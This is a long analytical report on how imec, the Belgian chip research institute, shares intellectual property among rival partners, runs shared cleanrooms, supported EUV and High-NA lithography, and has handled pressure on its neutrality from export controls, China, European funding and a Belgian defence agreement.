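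| Imec | Receives €62 million | The cleaning step, and shares of the etching method and of D's measurements | Everything except A's adaptation, within the limits agreed with D |

The other seven companies are chipmakers with the same rights as B.

B may use the etching method even though A's engineer helped invent it. A still has some advantages. Its engineer knows what the team tried and why some of it failed, and A can license the method to others. The €2 million of R2 work also gives A a version already fitted to its own wafers, while B has to do that work itself.

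With equal shares, C and E would have reason to complain, because they would pay as much as A and B for much narrower rights. Real contracts can adjust the fee to the scope of each firm's rights.

If a thirteenth company joined and the program still cost €60 million, each company's fee would fall to about €4.6 million. The original companies would each save almost €0.4 million a year, but one more company could use what they had paid to develop. Their reaction would depend on whether the newcomer was a supplier or a competitor. If one of the original 12 left instead, imec would have to find €5 million elsewhere, cut the work, or raise the other fees to about €5.5 million.

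### When joining pays

A company gains by joining if

**S + P − F − L > A**

Here *S* is the value to the company of shared results that its rivals also hold, *P* is the value of its private additions, *F* is its fees, and *L* is what it loses through leakage. *A* is what the company would gain by working alone, after paying for the research.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that chipmaker A could do the whole €60 million program in its own laboratory. The results would be worth €90 million to A if no rival had them, so working alone would bring a net €30 million. If rivals also had them, the same results would be worth only €40 million to A. It would gain another €6 million from its private additions, but pay €7 million in fees and lose €4 million to leakage. Joining would bring a net €35 million, so A should join.

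Different figures could easily reverse that conclusion. If A already owned most of the machines and could do the research for €50 million, working alone would bring €40 million, so it should stay out. It should also stay out if leakage cost it €10 million instead of €4 million, because joining would then bring only €29 million. The largest chipmakers have their own laboratories, so they are probably the closest to being better off working alone.

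A small company, by contrast, may be unable to do the research alone at any price, in which case *A* is close to zero and the company will accept worse terms. An institute that needs the largest firms cannot base its rules on what small ones will accept.

Sharing a result does not always reduce its value. When research helps chipmakers and their suppliers coordinate their timing, *S* can be higher because rivals hold the results.

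The value of working alone also depends on what the other companies do. If A stays out while the other 11 go ahead, the eight rival chipmakers among them will soon have similar results, and A's own will be worth less than €90 million. If they were worth €75 million, working alone would bring A only €15 million. Joining therefore becomes more attractive as others join. This helps imec once a program is under way, but it makes the first companies the hardest to sign. The host therefore has good reason to pay for the early experiments and to approach a few key companies first.

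Leakage is the hardest part to estimate. A rival may learn something from the questions a company's residents ask or the machines they book. Imec's researchers can also unintentionally carry ideas from private work into a shared program, even if a contract forbids them to disclose what they have learned.

### What partners have to take on trust

Each partner signs its own contract with imec and normally has no right to read the others, so it may not know whether a rival pays less or has wider rights. It may not even know that a restricted result exists, since imec can exclude it from the meeting where the result is discussed. A partner can judge whether its own deal is worth the money, but it has to trust imec to treat it fairly compared with its rivals.

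Some partners openly get better terms. In 2003 the core partners joined all seven of imec's programs on 45 nm chips. Shivakumar and colleagues report that Gilbert Declerck, then imec's chief executive, said these partners would get "certain advantages over companies that remain outside the core". A company that buys more can reasonably expect better terms, but unless an institute publishes those advantages, a smaller partner cannot tell a volume discount from favouritism.

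Imec uses a more open arrangement elsewhere. For its imec.icon projects, which bring together Flemish research groups and companies with public support, all parties sign the same contract. The template, imec's *Collaboration Agreement for Interdisciplinary Collaborative Research* (2019), sets out everyone's rights:

- Each party owns what it produces, though imec co-owns the results of the research groups.
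- If nobody can separate the contributions to a joint result, those who made it own it together.
- A co-owner can use the result and grant non-exclusive licences without asking or paying the others.
- A co-owner that stops paying for a joint patent gives up its share, but can buy a licence at market conditions.
- Confidentiality lasts for five years after the agreement ends.

The drawback of this openness is that existing partners can block new ones, because a company can join only if every member of the project's steering committee agrees. Such a rule could have stopped the 3D program, which had 34 partners, from growing, since any machine maker could have kept out its nearest rival.

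A neutral institute could keep separate contracts and still reduce the secrecy by publishing its standard terms and the range of its fees. An outside auditor, bound by confidentiality, could also read all the contracts and confirm each year that companies in the same position received the same treatment. Imec may do some of this privately, but Leten and colleagues do not mention it.

Another weakness is that partners can dispute the class of a result. Whether a result is R0 or R1 can depend on whether a resident's remark in a meeting counted as part of the invention. An equipment maker will want a finding about its machine classified as R1*, while a chipmaker will want it classified as R1. If the same imec researchers do shared and private work on one method, it may be unclear which project an idea came from.

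Imec has an interest in how results are classified, because it owns R0 outright, shares R1 and gets no rights to R2. Leten and colleagues describe a procedure for patent infringement but none for disagreements over classes, and they report no such disagreements. However, their interviews were with imec's managers, and partners might have recalled disagreements that the managers did not mention. A new institute should name an outside expert in its contracts to settle these disagreements quickly. It should also require researchers to record who contributed to each idea as they develop it, because memories will differ once the idea turns out to be valuable.

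R2 work can also undermine the sharing. A company could use it to patent the obvious next step after a shared result, leaving its rivals with licences worth less than they had expected. Imec agrees on the scope of R2 work in advance and keeps it limited, which gives it a chance to refuse such a project, but the other partners have to trust it to do so.

Imec's growing stock of rights creates a problem over time. Each program adds to the background IP that imec brings to the next, so companies may later pay an entrance fee for a program built on IP that their own fees funded. Imec has been accumulating this IP for thirty years, so a new institute would struggle to offer anything comparable, and partners have fewer alternatives than they did at the start. Imec has little reason to exploit their lack of alternatives as long as it needs the same companies to return, and its small licensing income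 suggests that it had not done so by 2013. Still, anyone founding an institute should decide what would happen to its IP if the institute closed or if a company or government took control of the institute.

### Changes since 2013

Leten and colleagues described co-ownership as the standard rule for R1, but Shivakumar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that imec holds the foreground IP and licenses it to all participating partners.

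Imec may have changed its practice. Even in 2013 it preferred to be the sole owner and to give the partner a licence that allowed sublicensing, because this gave it more control and reduced the administrative costs of patents. Ryckaert and Van den Broeck had already described the model as minimising the "dilution" of IP, presumably meaning it avoids spreading rights over too many owners. But Shivakumar and colleagues cover the subject in two paragraphs and may have left out the exceptions. A company that plans to license results to others should not assume it will be a co-owner.

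They also report that a partner can negotiate an exclusive licence, usually at extra cost, and that imec may ask for royalties if the partner brings the technology to market. Exclusive rights to a result that other partners helped fund would conflict with the idea of an IAP, so these terms probably apply to private work or to technology the programs no longer need. Royalties would change the terms of joining, since a company would then pay more as it became more successful.

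Around 2013 imec was also planning to combine its programs with those of a second institute in the life sciences. Each institute would own the research done on its own site, and they would jointly own any results that one helped produce at the other's site. Each could license the other's knowledge to its own partners. Leten and colleagues assumed that such licensing would not seriously interfere with the other institute's business because their partners worked in different industries, an assumption that two institutes serving the same industry could not make.

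There is little independent evidence on how the rules work in practice. Ryckaert and Van den Broeck's work is not independent, because imec's publication records list Ryckaert as an imec author. The teaching case *IMEC(A+B)* treats imec's investment in research on 300-millimetre wafers as a test that would expose the limits of the IP model as well as its strengths. The largest chipmakers joined that research, and many have stayed for two decades, which suggests that the terms were good enough for them. It is weak evidence of how the terms worked for smaller partners or for companies that left.

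In its report for 2025, imec still lists IAPs first among its forms of joint research, followed by work with single companies and joint development programs, often with suppliers. The report does not break down results by class, so readers cannot tell from it whether partners now share less than they did in 2013, as Leten and colleagues expected for research close to particular products.

Imec makes some results from one of its newer multi-partner programs public. The program began in 2021, deals with the environmental impact of chipmaking, and had 28 partner companies in 2025. Anyone can go online and use a version of imec's model for estimating a chip factory's emissions. Chipmakers and their suppliers lose little by letting outsiders use such a model, and they benefit if their customers trust its figures.

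## How rivals' staff and machines work under one roof

Imec's contracts specify which company may use a result. But the people who produce the results share cleanrooms, machines and corridors with their competitors, and a contract offers little protection if a rival can learn the result by glancing at a screen.

About 45 percent of the people working at imec are not on its payroll. This group includes students, contractors, temporary staff and the residents whom partner companies keep on site permanently. Imec gives no separate figure for residents, but they made up about a quarter of the team in the 3D program that Leten and colleagues studied. Before a resident starts, imec checks the person's work permit and nationality, any export or IP restrictions, and the terms of the partner's contract. It then enters the person in the staff database it uses to grant access to buildings and computer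 systems, so a partner's contract can determine which areas and files its residents can access.

Machines are easier to share than data. Each project has its own wafers and its own recipe, which lists the gases, temperatures and times the machine uses. Two rivals can use the same etching machine on the same day and learn nothing about each other, as long as neither can open the other's recipe or measurements.

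Rivals can also work separately with imec on the same subject. At a conference in December 2025, imec presented separate results with TSMC and with Intel on transistors made from sheets of material a few atoms thick. The TSMC work produced transistors with record performance. The Intel work improved the electrical contacts and the gate, which switches a transistor on and off. Both companies drew on imec's experience in a difficult field.

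### Steering without a vote

Without a vote, partners influence imec's research through regular contact with its staff and through their decisions about what to pay for.

Imec has key account managers and technical account managers for its partners, so a company can raise in private what it would not say in front of a competitor. Program meetings and steering committees follow the work in progress, and workshops cover single technologies in depth. Imec also holds a Partner Technical Week twice a year and a more general event, the imec Technology Forum, several times a year in different parts of the world.

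According to imec, these contacts define its roadmap and what it offers companies. Even so, imec usually makes the first proposal. EEJournal's *Mapping Out Research in Northern Europe* describes how, in 2011, Jo De Boeck, a director at the Holst Centre, imec's branch in Eindhoven, worked out which programs the industry needed and then found companies to pay for them. He was careful to call imec a partnership and not a consortium. Many of the topics came from the list of unsolved problems in the roadmap that the chip industry published at the time. Imec first tested whether a method from a university laboratory could work under industrial conditions, and looked for an alternative if it could not.

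Imec still launches programs in much the same way. At a Partner Technical Week in 2025, it introduced its partners to a program on superconducting computing, which uses circuits that carry current without resistance, and then began negotiating with them. Another program, on making power electronics from gallium nitride on 300-millimetre wafers, started that year with only five partners: GlobalFoundries, a foundry; Synopsys, which sells chip design software; KLA, which makes inspection equipment; and AIXTRON and Veeco, direct competitors that sell machines for growing gallium nitride.

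Suppose 12 companies fund an institute equally, and five of them want it to study a new kind of memory. If the 12 decide by majority vote, the proposal fails. At imec, the five can have their program as long as their fees cover it. A company with unusual needs does less well, because no other company will share the cost.

A partner's influence depends heavily on money. A core partner can withdraw far more of imec's income than a materials supplier in a single program can, and imec's managers know this without being threatened. Imec does not make clear whether its steering committees make decisions or only give advice. A company about to join should ask, since a small partner may have no other formal way to change a program after signing.

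### Why equipment makers lend their machines

Many of imec's machines come from suppliers that provide them free or at reduced prices, often as part of a joint development program.

An equipment maker cannot fully test a new machine in its own factory. A wafer passes through hundreds of steps before it becomes a set of chips, and each maker builds machines for only a few of them. A machine that deposits a perfect film on a blank wafer may fail on one that already carries several layers from other companies' machines. Imec can supply such wafers and test whether the finished device works. The maker learns about faults while it can still change the design, and its future customers become familiar with the machine before it goes on sale.

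Some invented figures show why lending a machine to imec can be good business. Suppose a machine costs €12 million to build and sells for €20 million, and a chipmaker that adopts it will order ten, giving the equipment maker a margin of €80 million. Lending one machine to that chipmaker pays if it raises the chance of winning the order by more than 15 percentage points. If four such chipmakers can see the machine at imec, raising the chance by about 4 points with each is enough. A shared laboratory is therefore a better place to lend a machine than any one customer's laboratory, provided the customers are actually present there.

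The supplier also risks having the machine perform badly in front of its customers. The limits on sharing in class R1* reduce this risk.

Machines lent by suppliers also create a problem for neutrality. A chipmaker that copies a process from imec has a reason to buy the machines imec used to develop it. If imec chose those machines because they were free, a richer supplier could gain an advantage over one with a better product. A new institute should decide in advance how it will choose between rival machines, and let rejected suppliers bring in theirs for comparison later.

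Imec also buys equipment with public money. NanoIC, the pilot line that governments largely fund, is to receive almost 100 machines, and imec has begun to buy equipment for it through tenders. But imec still relies on close relations with a few suppliers. In 2025 it extended its partnerships with the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron and with the German optics company ZEISS, which is also putting more money into the pilot line.

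### What imec did for EUV lithography

According to Lu's *Imec celebrates its 40th anniversary in an era of chip nationalism*, imec considers starting its EUV program and building its 300-millimetre cleanroom the two decisions that most shaped its history. ASML built the EUV machines, however, and it is easy to give imec too much credit.

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure follows from a short formula:

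**line width = k₁ × λ / NA**

Here λ is the wavelength of the light (13.5 nm for EUV), and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the photoresist, and cannot go below 0.25. According to imec's *High NA EUV lithography*, the first generation of EUV machines has an NA of 0.33 and the new High-NA machines have 0.55. With a k₁ of 0.33, the older machines print lines 13.5 nm wide and the new ones print lines about 8 nm wide. A chipmaker can also get finer patterns from an older machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and makes errors more likely.

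ASML shipped its first two EUV machines in 2006, one to imec and the other to a research centre in Albany, New York. They were far too slow for a factory, but chipmakers could expose test wafers on them and resist suppliers could find out how their materials behaved under EUV light. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with EUV only in 2018 and 2019. For much of the time in between, resist suppliers had very few places where they could work on a full EUV machine.

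High-NA repeated the problem on a larger scale. ZEISS had to make mirrors twice as large and ten times as heavy as before, and the finished machine weighs around 150 tons, according to imec. With the stronger optics, the depth over which the image stays sharp falls with the square of NA, here to a little over a third of its former value, so the resist has to be thinner. That leaves less of it to protect the wafer during etching. The new optics also shrink the pattern by different amounts in its two directions, so they need different masks (the plates that carry the pattern) and software corrections.

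Imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing* credits the institute with having resists, underlayers, masks, measurement methods and etching techniques ready in time for the first High NA EUV lithography scanner. Suppliers provided much of the material, and imec tested the parts together, since a good resist is of no use if the next etching step destroys the pattern.

In a 2023 memorandum, ASML and imec planned to start by studying the process on ASML's first High-NA scanner, the EXE:5000, in a joint laboratory with the leading chipmakers and their suppliers. They would then move to the next model, the EXE:5200, on imec's pilot line in Leuven. ASML argued that without large investments the wider industry would not be sure of access to the technology after 2025.

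The joint laboratory opened on 3 June 2024 in Veldhoven, the Dutch town where ASML has its headquarters. ASML (2024) reported that the scanner there had already printed dense lines 10 nm wide, the first of their kind. Later that year imec used it to print 8 nm lines in a single exposure. In 2025 imec reported the first electrical tests of metal lines made this way. A printed line can look right under a microscope and still have a break in it, so chipmakers need to check that it conducts. According to an imec leaflet (2026), international chipmakers have access to the laboratory.

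In March 2025 ASML and imec signed a five-year agreement to install ASML's whole product range in imec's cleanroom, with support from the EU, Flanders and the Dutch government. Imec (2026) announced on 18 March 2026 that the High-NA scanner had arrived, somewhat earlier than the planned second quarter. Installation and testing take months, however, and imec expected to finish them only by the fourth quarter of 2026. The Veldhoven laboratory was to stay open to imec and its partners until then. The delivery therefore does not show that partners are already using the Leuven machine for their research.

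### What would have happened without imec

ASML would almost certainly have developed EUV without imec. It had a strong commercial reason to do so, and in 2012 its largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in the company and agreed to fund some of its research, including work on EUV.

Chipmakers acquired their own High-NA scanners without waiting for imec's in Leuven. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, installed an EXE:5200B High-NA scanner in September 2025. By the end of that year, Intel had completed acceptance tests on the same model, and Samsung had reportedly received its first.

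By September 2026, Intel had exposed a million wafers on High-NA machines, about three-quarters of all wafers ever exposed on them, according to Amir's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* (2026). That leaves roughly 330,000 for everyone else, including the laboratory in Veldhoven. Evertiq's *Intel Foundry and ASML report High NA EUV production milestone* (2026) says Intel's total includes wafers for testing the machines and for research, as well as volume production of some layers of its Panther Lake processors.

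The numbers show that a rich chipmaker can learn to use such a machine on its own. But Intel has no duty to share what it learned from its million wafers, so the numbers don't measure how much the rest of the industry learned. For a resist supplier that has no scanner, a few thousand wafers in a joint laboratory may be more useful than Intel's million.

The last column of this table is a judgment based on that evidence:

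| Who | Work on High-NA | Would it have happened without imec? |
|---|---|---|
| ZEISS and ASML | Optics and the machine | Yes |
| Large chipmakers | Buying scanners and fitting them to their own products | Yes, perhaps with more problems at the start |
| Resist and other suppliers | New materials, masks and measuring equipment | Mostly, but later and often separately for each customer |
| Imec | Testing all the parts together and giving many companies access | Only in part, at ASML or inside single chipmakers |

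Imec's main contribution was probably to help suppliers get ready at the same time as the machine. Nobody has measured how much time this saved. Most accounts come from imec and ASML, which both benefit if the partnership looks indispensable. ASML's willingness to run a laboratory with imec is better evidence, because ASML could have invited chipmakers and resist suppliers to Veldhoven on its own.

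High-NA fell behind schedule despite the joint work. When the first wafers came out of the Veldhoven laboratory, imec expected the technology to enter high-volume manufacturing in 2025 or 2026. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has since said this will happen in 2027 and 2028, according to TrendForce. Intel produced a few layers with it sooner, so the size of the delay depends on what counts as high volume.

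Imec also uses the machines for research that makers of processors or memory would have little reason to prioritize. In May, imec (2026) presented what it called the first quantum dot qubit device made with High-NA EUV. The gaps between its qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are barely 6 nm.

ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners, so imec could work closely with it, even in a laboratory in ASML's home town, without favouring it over a direct competitor. Resist makers and etching companies do have direct competitors at imec, so a joint laboratory with one of them would raise much harder questions about favouritism.

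### How imec protects secrets

Imec names information leaks and espionage among the risks it has to manage. Its partners also face these risks outside the institute. In August 2025, prosecutors in Taiwan charged a former TSMC engineer who had gone to work for Tokyo Electron, accusing him of obtaining secrets about TSMC's 2 nm process from former colleagues. Both companies work with imec, but the alleged theft took place in Taiwan and had nothing to do with the institute.

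Imec's first protection is to limit what each person can access. In 2025 it tightened its control of user accounts and continued to install software that looks for confidential data leaving its systems. A security operations centre watches for intrusions. Imec also checked the networks of university research groups connected to its own, because outsiders might find these easier to break into than a chip laboratory.

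The cleanroom needs its own security measures, because a password that protects a recipe on a server does not stop a visitor from reading a label on a box of wafers or seeing which machine a competitor has booked. Imec asks its staff to keep their desks clear, and in 2025 it began a project to improve security inside its fabs that continues in 2026. It has published few details of that project or of how it separates rival projects in the cleanroom. Those details would help a thief, so partners have to ask for them in private. A new institute would find it easier to put sensitive projects in separate rooms from the start than to rearrange a working fab.

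Imec has a code of conduct for its own staff and asks partner companies to follow another, which covers research integrity and competition law. Competition law matters because competitors' employees meet at imec every week. They may discuss why a resist fails, but if they went on to discuss prices or how much each company plans to produce, they could break the law even if they shared no technical secrets. Imec has written guidelines to explain these risks.

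Imec's staff have a financial reason to keep secrets, because information security is one of the company-wide targets on which their bonuses are based. Partners can also write security requirements into their contracts and carry out their own assessments. Large chipmakers have specialists for this, but a small supplier may have to rely on checks made by others.

For suspected leaks, imec has a procedure for containing a cyber incident, restoring its systems and reviewing what went wrong. It also has a confidential channel for reporting misconduct, which partners and their residents may use. It aims to acknowledge a report within 7 days and to finish a full investigation within 90 days of acknowledging it. Imec's own employees run the channel, so a partner that suspected imec's researchers of passing its data to a rival would have to complain to their colleagues. An outside investigator would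 be more convincing.

No case of one partner stealing another's secrets at imec seems to have become public, but the victim, the accused company and imec would all have reasons to settle such a case quietly. Imec's business conduct figures for 2025 show no corruption convictions, fines, political donations or late payments, but they do not cover leaks. One stated aim of its data protection work is to reduce the number of "data leakage incidents", which suggests that there are some, though they could be as minor as an email to the wrong address. Imec could publish a yearly count of leaks by severity, without naming anyone, so that partners would know whether its controls were improving.

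Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, deepened its decade-old partnership with imec in 2025, and companies with much more to lose from leaks have stayed longer. They presumably think the research they get is worth more than the information they lose.

Access systems can't erase what residents remember after they go home, so a careful partner assumes that its rivals will learn something from whatever it brings to Leuven. It keeps its most valuable recipes in its own fabs and uses private R2 projects for closely related work.

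## How governments put neutrality under strain

Imec can keep competing companies' process recipes separate in its cleanroom, but governments can decide which companies may work there. Imec has largely kept its neutrality between firms, which requires giving no company an advantage over its competitors. But as tensions between the United States and China grew, it gave up neutrality between states and stopped accepting companies from every country on the same terms.

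Belgium has no large chipmaker, so imec has not faced pressure to favour a home company. But this does not help when another state wants to keep a foreign company out.

Van den hove told CSIS in March 2024 that imec was "like the Switzerland of semiconductors". He named companies from the United States, Europe, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of those it could work with. When his host later asked about China, he said it had become "impossible to work with everybody". Switzerland is neutral between states and belongs to no military alliance. Imec is based in Belgium, a NATO member, and follows American export rules even where European law is looser. The comparison therefore holds only for companies from a group of friendly countries.

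### The Eureka refusal

In 2008 imec announced that it would join no projects under Eureka, a European initiative for joint research between companies and laboratories in which each government generally pays for its own country's participants. Its reason, quoted by Wessner and Howell, was that these projects often served as "a form of support for national champions", which are home companies that a government supports for reasons of security or prestige. If imec had helped one country's chipmaker at that government's expense, the chipmaker's rivals in Leuven would have had good reason to complain.

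The refusal probably cost imec little, since it had earned more than half its revenue from sources other than government for over ten years. It later took a limited part in some Eureka projects, but Wessner and Howell do not explain what changed.

Imec had already worked with a government to benefit one of that country's large companies. In 2005 it opened a site in Eindhoven, its first outside Flanders, at the request of the Dutch electronics company Philips and with support from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, according to IO+'s *20 years of imec in the Netherlands* (2026). Jo De Boeck, now imec's chief strategy officer, said the need to support major companies such as Philips drove the expansion. The difference from Eureka may be that in Eindhoven imec could choose the research and recruit other partners itself.

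### The research company with SMIC

On 23 June 2015 imec agreed to become a shareholder in a Chinese research company. SMIC (2015), China's largest chip foundry, announced the venture in Beijing's Great Hall of the People, where China's leader and King Philippe of Belgium watched the signing. SMIC was to hold the majority, with Huawei, imec and the American chip designer Qualcomm as minority shareholders. Electronics360 reported at the time that Van den hove called imec's investment "very, very small".

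Imec's processing technology mattered more to the venture than its money. The venture was to build on that technology to develop a 14 nm process for mass production. Qualcomm (2015) described the goal as boosting China's semiconductor capabilities.

Imec was taking a share in a company controlled by SMIC, an obvious national champion. In an ordinary program, imec owns no part of a partner's business. The deal is hard to reconcile with the reasons imec gave for refusing Eureka.

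Imec's other partners probably found the venture easier to accept because SMIC was behind the industry's leaders and the project would help it catch up. SMIC had reached 28 nm, while Intel and Samsung were already supplying 14 nm-class chips. Qualcomm's participation also meant that an American company shared the political risk.

That risk soon grew. China's premier, Li Keqiang, visited imec in October 2018 and spoke of "vast business opportunities". Within eight months, the US Commerce Department had added Huawei to its entity list. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to the foreign organisations on that list. Further controls on China's access to chip technology followed.

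Van den hove told The Japan Times that by July 2021 imec had fewer than five people in China and did no research there. It still took part in a scholarship program for postdoctoral researchers from China. Local media also reported that in February 2021 it had joined the semiconductor industry association of Wuxi, a city in an important chip-making region. Imec does not seem to have explained publicly how or when it left the SMIC venture.

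### Why a Belgian institute follows American rules

American export controls apply in Leuven because machines and software from the United States generally stay under American rules after they leave the country, as do some foreign products made with them. Imec works with American equipment makers such as Applied Materials and KLA. Before passing a process developed on their machines to a Chinese company on a US export restriction list, Imec would have to check whether it needed an American licence.

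Van den hove told CSIS that imec had changed its strategy "completely" to fit the American restrictions. The change was voluntary, he said, because the European rules were "a little more tolerant".

The law did not require imec to leave China, but imec had little room to choose differently. Van den hove said its key partners were in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and companies pay for most of its work. Imec gave up a growing market by leaving China, but it could have lost partners, machines and software all at once in a quarrel with Washington.

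The US government had taken an interest in imec by then. A White House supply chain review mentioned imec alongside ASML in June 2021. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA official at the Center for a New American Security, told The Japan Times that he would be "stunned" if American officials were not discussing imec with the European Union. Van den hove confirmed only that there were "many discussions going on" and declined to name the participants.

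Belgium would have faced this pressure even if it had a large chip company. The Netherlands has ASML, but in July 2021 the Dutch government had still not licensed it to ship one of its most advanced machines to China. The United States had made clear that it wanted the technology to stay in the Netherlands.

### What remains of the Chinese links

In the last detailed statement on imec's Chinese projects, Van den hove told visitors from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington that imec worked with Chinese organisations only on "non-critical" projects and was "winding them down at a very high speed". CEPA's undated article appeared after imec won its European Chips Act funding in 2024. In October 2024, Wessner and Howell wrote that the world's top chip companies took part in imec's programs, "with the exception of major Chinese entities".

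As of 2026, imec lists research facilities in Belgium, elsewhere in Europe, the United States and the Gulf states, but none in China. No major Chinese chipmaker appears to take part in its advanced programs, though some smaller contracts may have survived. An institute that wants the public to judge its neutrality should publish a list of its partners' home countries, which imec could do without revealing any company's terms.

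Chinese researchers are harder to count than Chinese companies, and it is unclear whether the scholarship program still runs. Belgian authorities have deported Chinese researchers at imec whom they suspected of spying. Van den hove confirmed one such case to The Japan Times in 2021. He said other people had also broken imec's code of conduct, and that they were not all citizens of one country.

Suspicion has not eased since. In May 2026 police at Brussels Airport arrested a Chinese man living in Leuven, according to The Brussels Times' *Chinese national arrested for spying at Belgian semiconductor company* (2026). He had held a senior research post at BelGaN, the successor to Mietec in Oudenaarde that went bankrupt in 2024, and prosecutors suspect him of passing trade secrets about gallium nitride chips to China. Prosecutors have not linked the case to imec. But imec also works on gallium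 nitride and recruits in Leuven, so it may find it harder to treat Chinese applicants like any others, even those with no link to a Chinese company.

### Europe's claim on imec

While imec was leaving China, European governments were tying it more closely to their own plans. They pay more than half the cost of NanoIC, its new pilot line. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission and Matthias Diependaele, the head of the Flemish government, attended the opening of the line's first cleanroom extension in February 2026, according to *imec opens NanoIC pilot line to drive innovation in sub-2 nm SoC* (2026). Virkkunen, whose portfolio is technological sovereignty, security and democracy, had already visited imec to discuss the European Chips Act, its revision in 2026 and what imec could do for Europe's economic resilience.

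Van den hove had warned that public chip programs would be a setback if every region tried to do everything under local control, because they would duplicate work, raise costs and slow innovation. He wanted each region to build on its strengths and rely on its allies for the rest. Imec would benefit from this division of labour, but his advice also matched the way the industry works.

Imec itself now uses some of the language of self-sufficiency. In June 2026 it described an agreement with Eindhoven University of Technology as important for "Europe's semiconductor sovereignty" (imec, 2026). It may have chosen those words mainly to please its funders. For TSMC or Samsung, the conditions attached to the funding matter more than this wording, especially any that give European companies earlier access to the pilot line or restrict where the results can go.

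Europe can fund chip research without favouring a national champion. In late 2022 imec joined the French laboratory CEA-Leti, Germany's Fraunhofer and Finland's VTT in PREVAIL, a project to build shared facilities for AI chips. The European Union provides half of the project's €156 million budget, and the four host governments provide the other half. The plan was to open the facilities to smaller chipmakers, start-ups and research institutions by May 2026. These users could not build such facilities themselves, and helping them does little harm to the large companies that pay for imec's main programs.

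### Sites that other governments support

Imec has branches in 14 countries by IO+'s count, and governments have helped pay for several of its research sites. Spain and the region of Andalusia agreed in March 2024 to finance a cleanroom in Málaga that imec would operate. Seven months later, they were reportedly still negotiating the amount.

In the United States, imec has centres in Florida and California and works with Purdue University in Indiana on new materials. Van den hove told CSIS that imec had to help train people there and "innovate on U.S. soil" to take part in the American chips program. *Imec Expands Global Footprint of imec.ventures with Dedicated US Presence* (Oliver, 2026) reports that imec set up teams in Silicon Valley and on the East Coast in May 2026 to support start-ups.

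Imec added two more sites in November 2026. One is a centre in Finland for photonics, the use of light to carry and process data (Design & Reuse, *Imec launches new Finnish Photonics R&D centre*). The other, imec's first research base in Japan, is a team at Hokkaido University in Sapporo that works on photonics and on building optical connections into chip packages. The team is to grow to about 15 people over five years with backing from METI, Japan's economy ministry (Evertiq, *Imec sets up first R&D base in Japan, in Hokkaido*, 2026).

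Imec expects the Japanese work to help its partners, including Rapidus, bring products to market. Eight Japanese companies back Rapidus, and in April 2024 the Japanese government announced $3.9 billion for it. Rapidus has been a core partner of imec since 2023 and hopes to make 2 nm chips, in competition with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The Japanese government is therefore supporting research that should help its own national champion, which is what imec objected to in Eureka.

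Imec seems to have moved from avoiding work for national champions to working for several of them, though fifteen researchers will not change the balance between chipmakers. Such work can still be neutral between firms if imec would accept a similar offer from South Korea or the United States, but it becomes favouritism if one government can buy its champion something that the others cannot get.

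Foreign sites give imec more sources of money and talent, so it depends less on Flanders, but they also subject some of its work to other countries' laws. Research done in Florida falls directly under American export law, and a government that helps pay for a site can make demands about who works there. A new institute should therefore keep the research that all its partners need in the country whose rules they find easiest to accept.

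### The defence agreement

On 30 October 2026 imec signed a five-year partnership with Belgium's Defence Ministry. Imec will receive €10 million a year, according to *Belgian defence sector signs 'historic' agreement with domestic tech research centre* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The money comes from ODIN, a program through which Belgium plans to invest €3.7 billion in defence innovation between 2026 and 2035 (Bicer, 2026, *Belgium to invest $4.2B in defense innovation under new program*).

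The first projects include secure battlefield communication and compact radar and laser systems that could detect drones. Imec will develop the technology and leave production to start-ups and defence companies. Its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said the work would take years. He said chip technology takes at least two years, even when all the research is already complete.

The agreement is with Belgium's federal government because the regions do not run defence. Imec therefore now answers to a second Belgian government, which has its own aims. Link Magazine, a Dutch trade publication, describes the deal as part of Europe's effort to rely less on foreign technology for its defence. It also reports that imec will contribute to national and international defence programs, so the work may extend beyond the Belgian army.

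Imec had been looking for this kind of customer. In March it exhibited at a defence industry fair in Brussels, as it announced in *BEDEX 2026*. In *Technologies for defense, security and resilience*, imec offers a "sovereign, high-tech breeding ground" for trusted systems, including navigation for drones that have lost their satellite signal. The document lists no military work that imec would refuse.

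No partner company or outside critic appears to have commented publicly on the agreement. This silence is weak evidence of what partners think, because chipmakers seldom discuss their research contracts in public and could raise any objection with their account managers. They may also see no threat, since the yearly payment is less than 1 percent of imec's 2025 operating income and radar for the Belgian army has little to do with next-generation processors.

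Partners would have more reason to object if military secrecy spread into shared work. If a radar chip used a process from a joint program, Belgium might want to limit who could see improvements to that process. Residents from Taiwan or South Korea could lose access to a room or a machine that their employer had helped pay for. The defence minister, Theo Francken, also wants Belgian companies to handle the commercial side as far as possible. Imec has avoided giving Belgian companies that kind of preference in its international programs.

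### What an institute can promise and what a state can override

Most advanced chips are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Flemish Peace Institute (Vlaams Vredesinstituut, 2025) observes that almost everything now seems to be becoming dual-use. It expects companies and research institutions to take a larger part in managing the risks, but control remains the exclusive power of government, which no contract between imec and a partner can change. Flanders, which funds imec, also has its own export control system, so the same government can support a project and restrict exports from it.

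The following table compares four ways to protect neutrality with the powers that governments keep:

| Commitment | What it protects against | What a government can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Several funders | One funder using its money to dictate the program | Forbid companies under its laws to share technology with the institute |
| Open, published entry rules | The institute refusing a company to please a rival | Ban named companies, or citizens of certain countries, from certain research |
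| Limits on defence work | A gradual shift towards secret or military projects | Restrict the export of civilian results that have military uses |
| A host state without a champion | Pressure to favour a home company | Create a champion later, or enforce export controls for security reasons |

Having several funders worked well for imec as long as their interests differed. Imec could turn down Eureka because companies paid for most of its work. Having several funders did not protect it over China, because its most important partners came from the United States and countries aligned with it. To stay neutral between rival blocs, an institute would need substantial money and equipment from each, and either bloc could still withdraw its share, however carefully the agreements were drafted.

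Published entry rules would at least make exclusions visible. An institute could admit any company that accepts its standard terms, unless the law forbids it. If management wanted to exclude more companies than the law requires, as imec did with China, it would have to announce the decision and give its reasons. Partners could then tell a security decision from a favour to a competitor. Imec negotiates with each company separately and has no such public rule.

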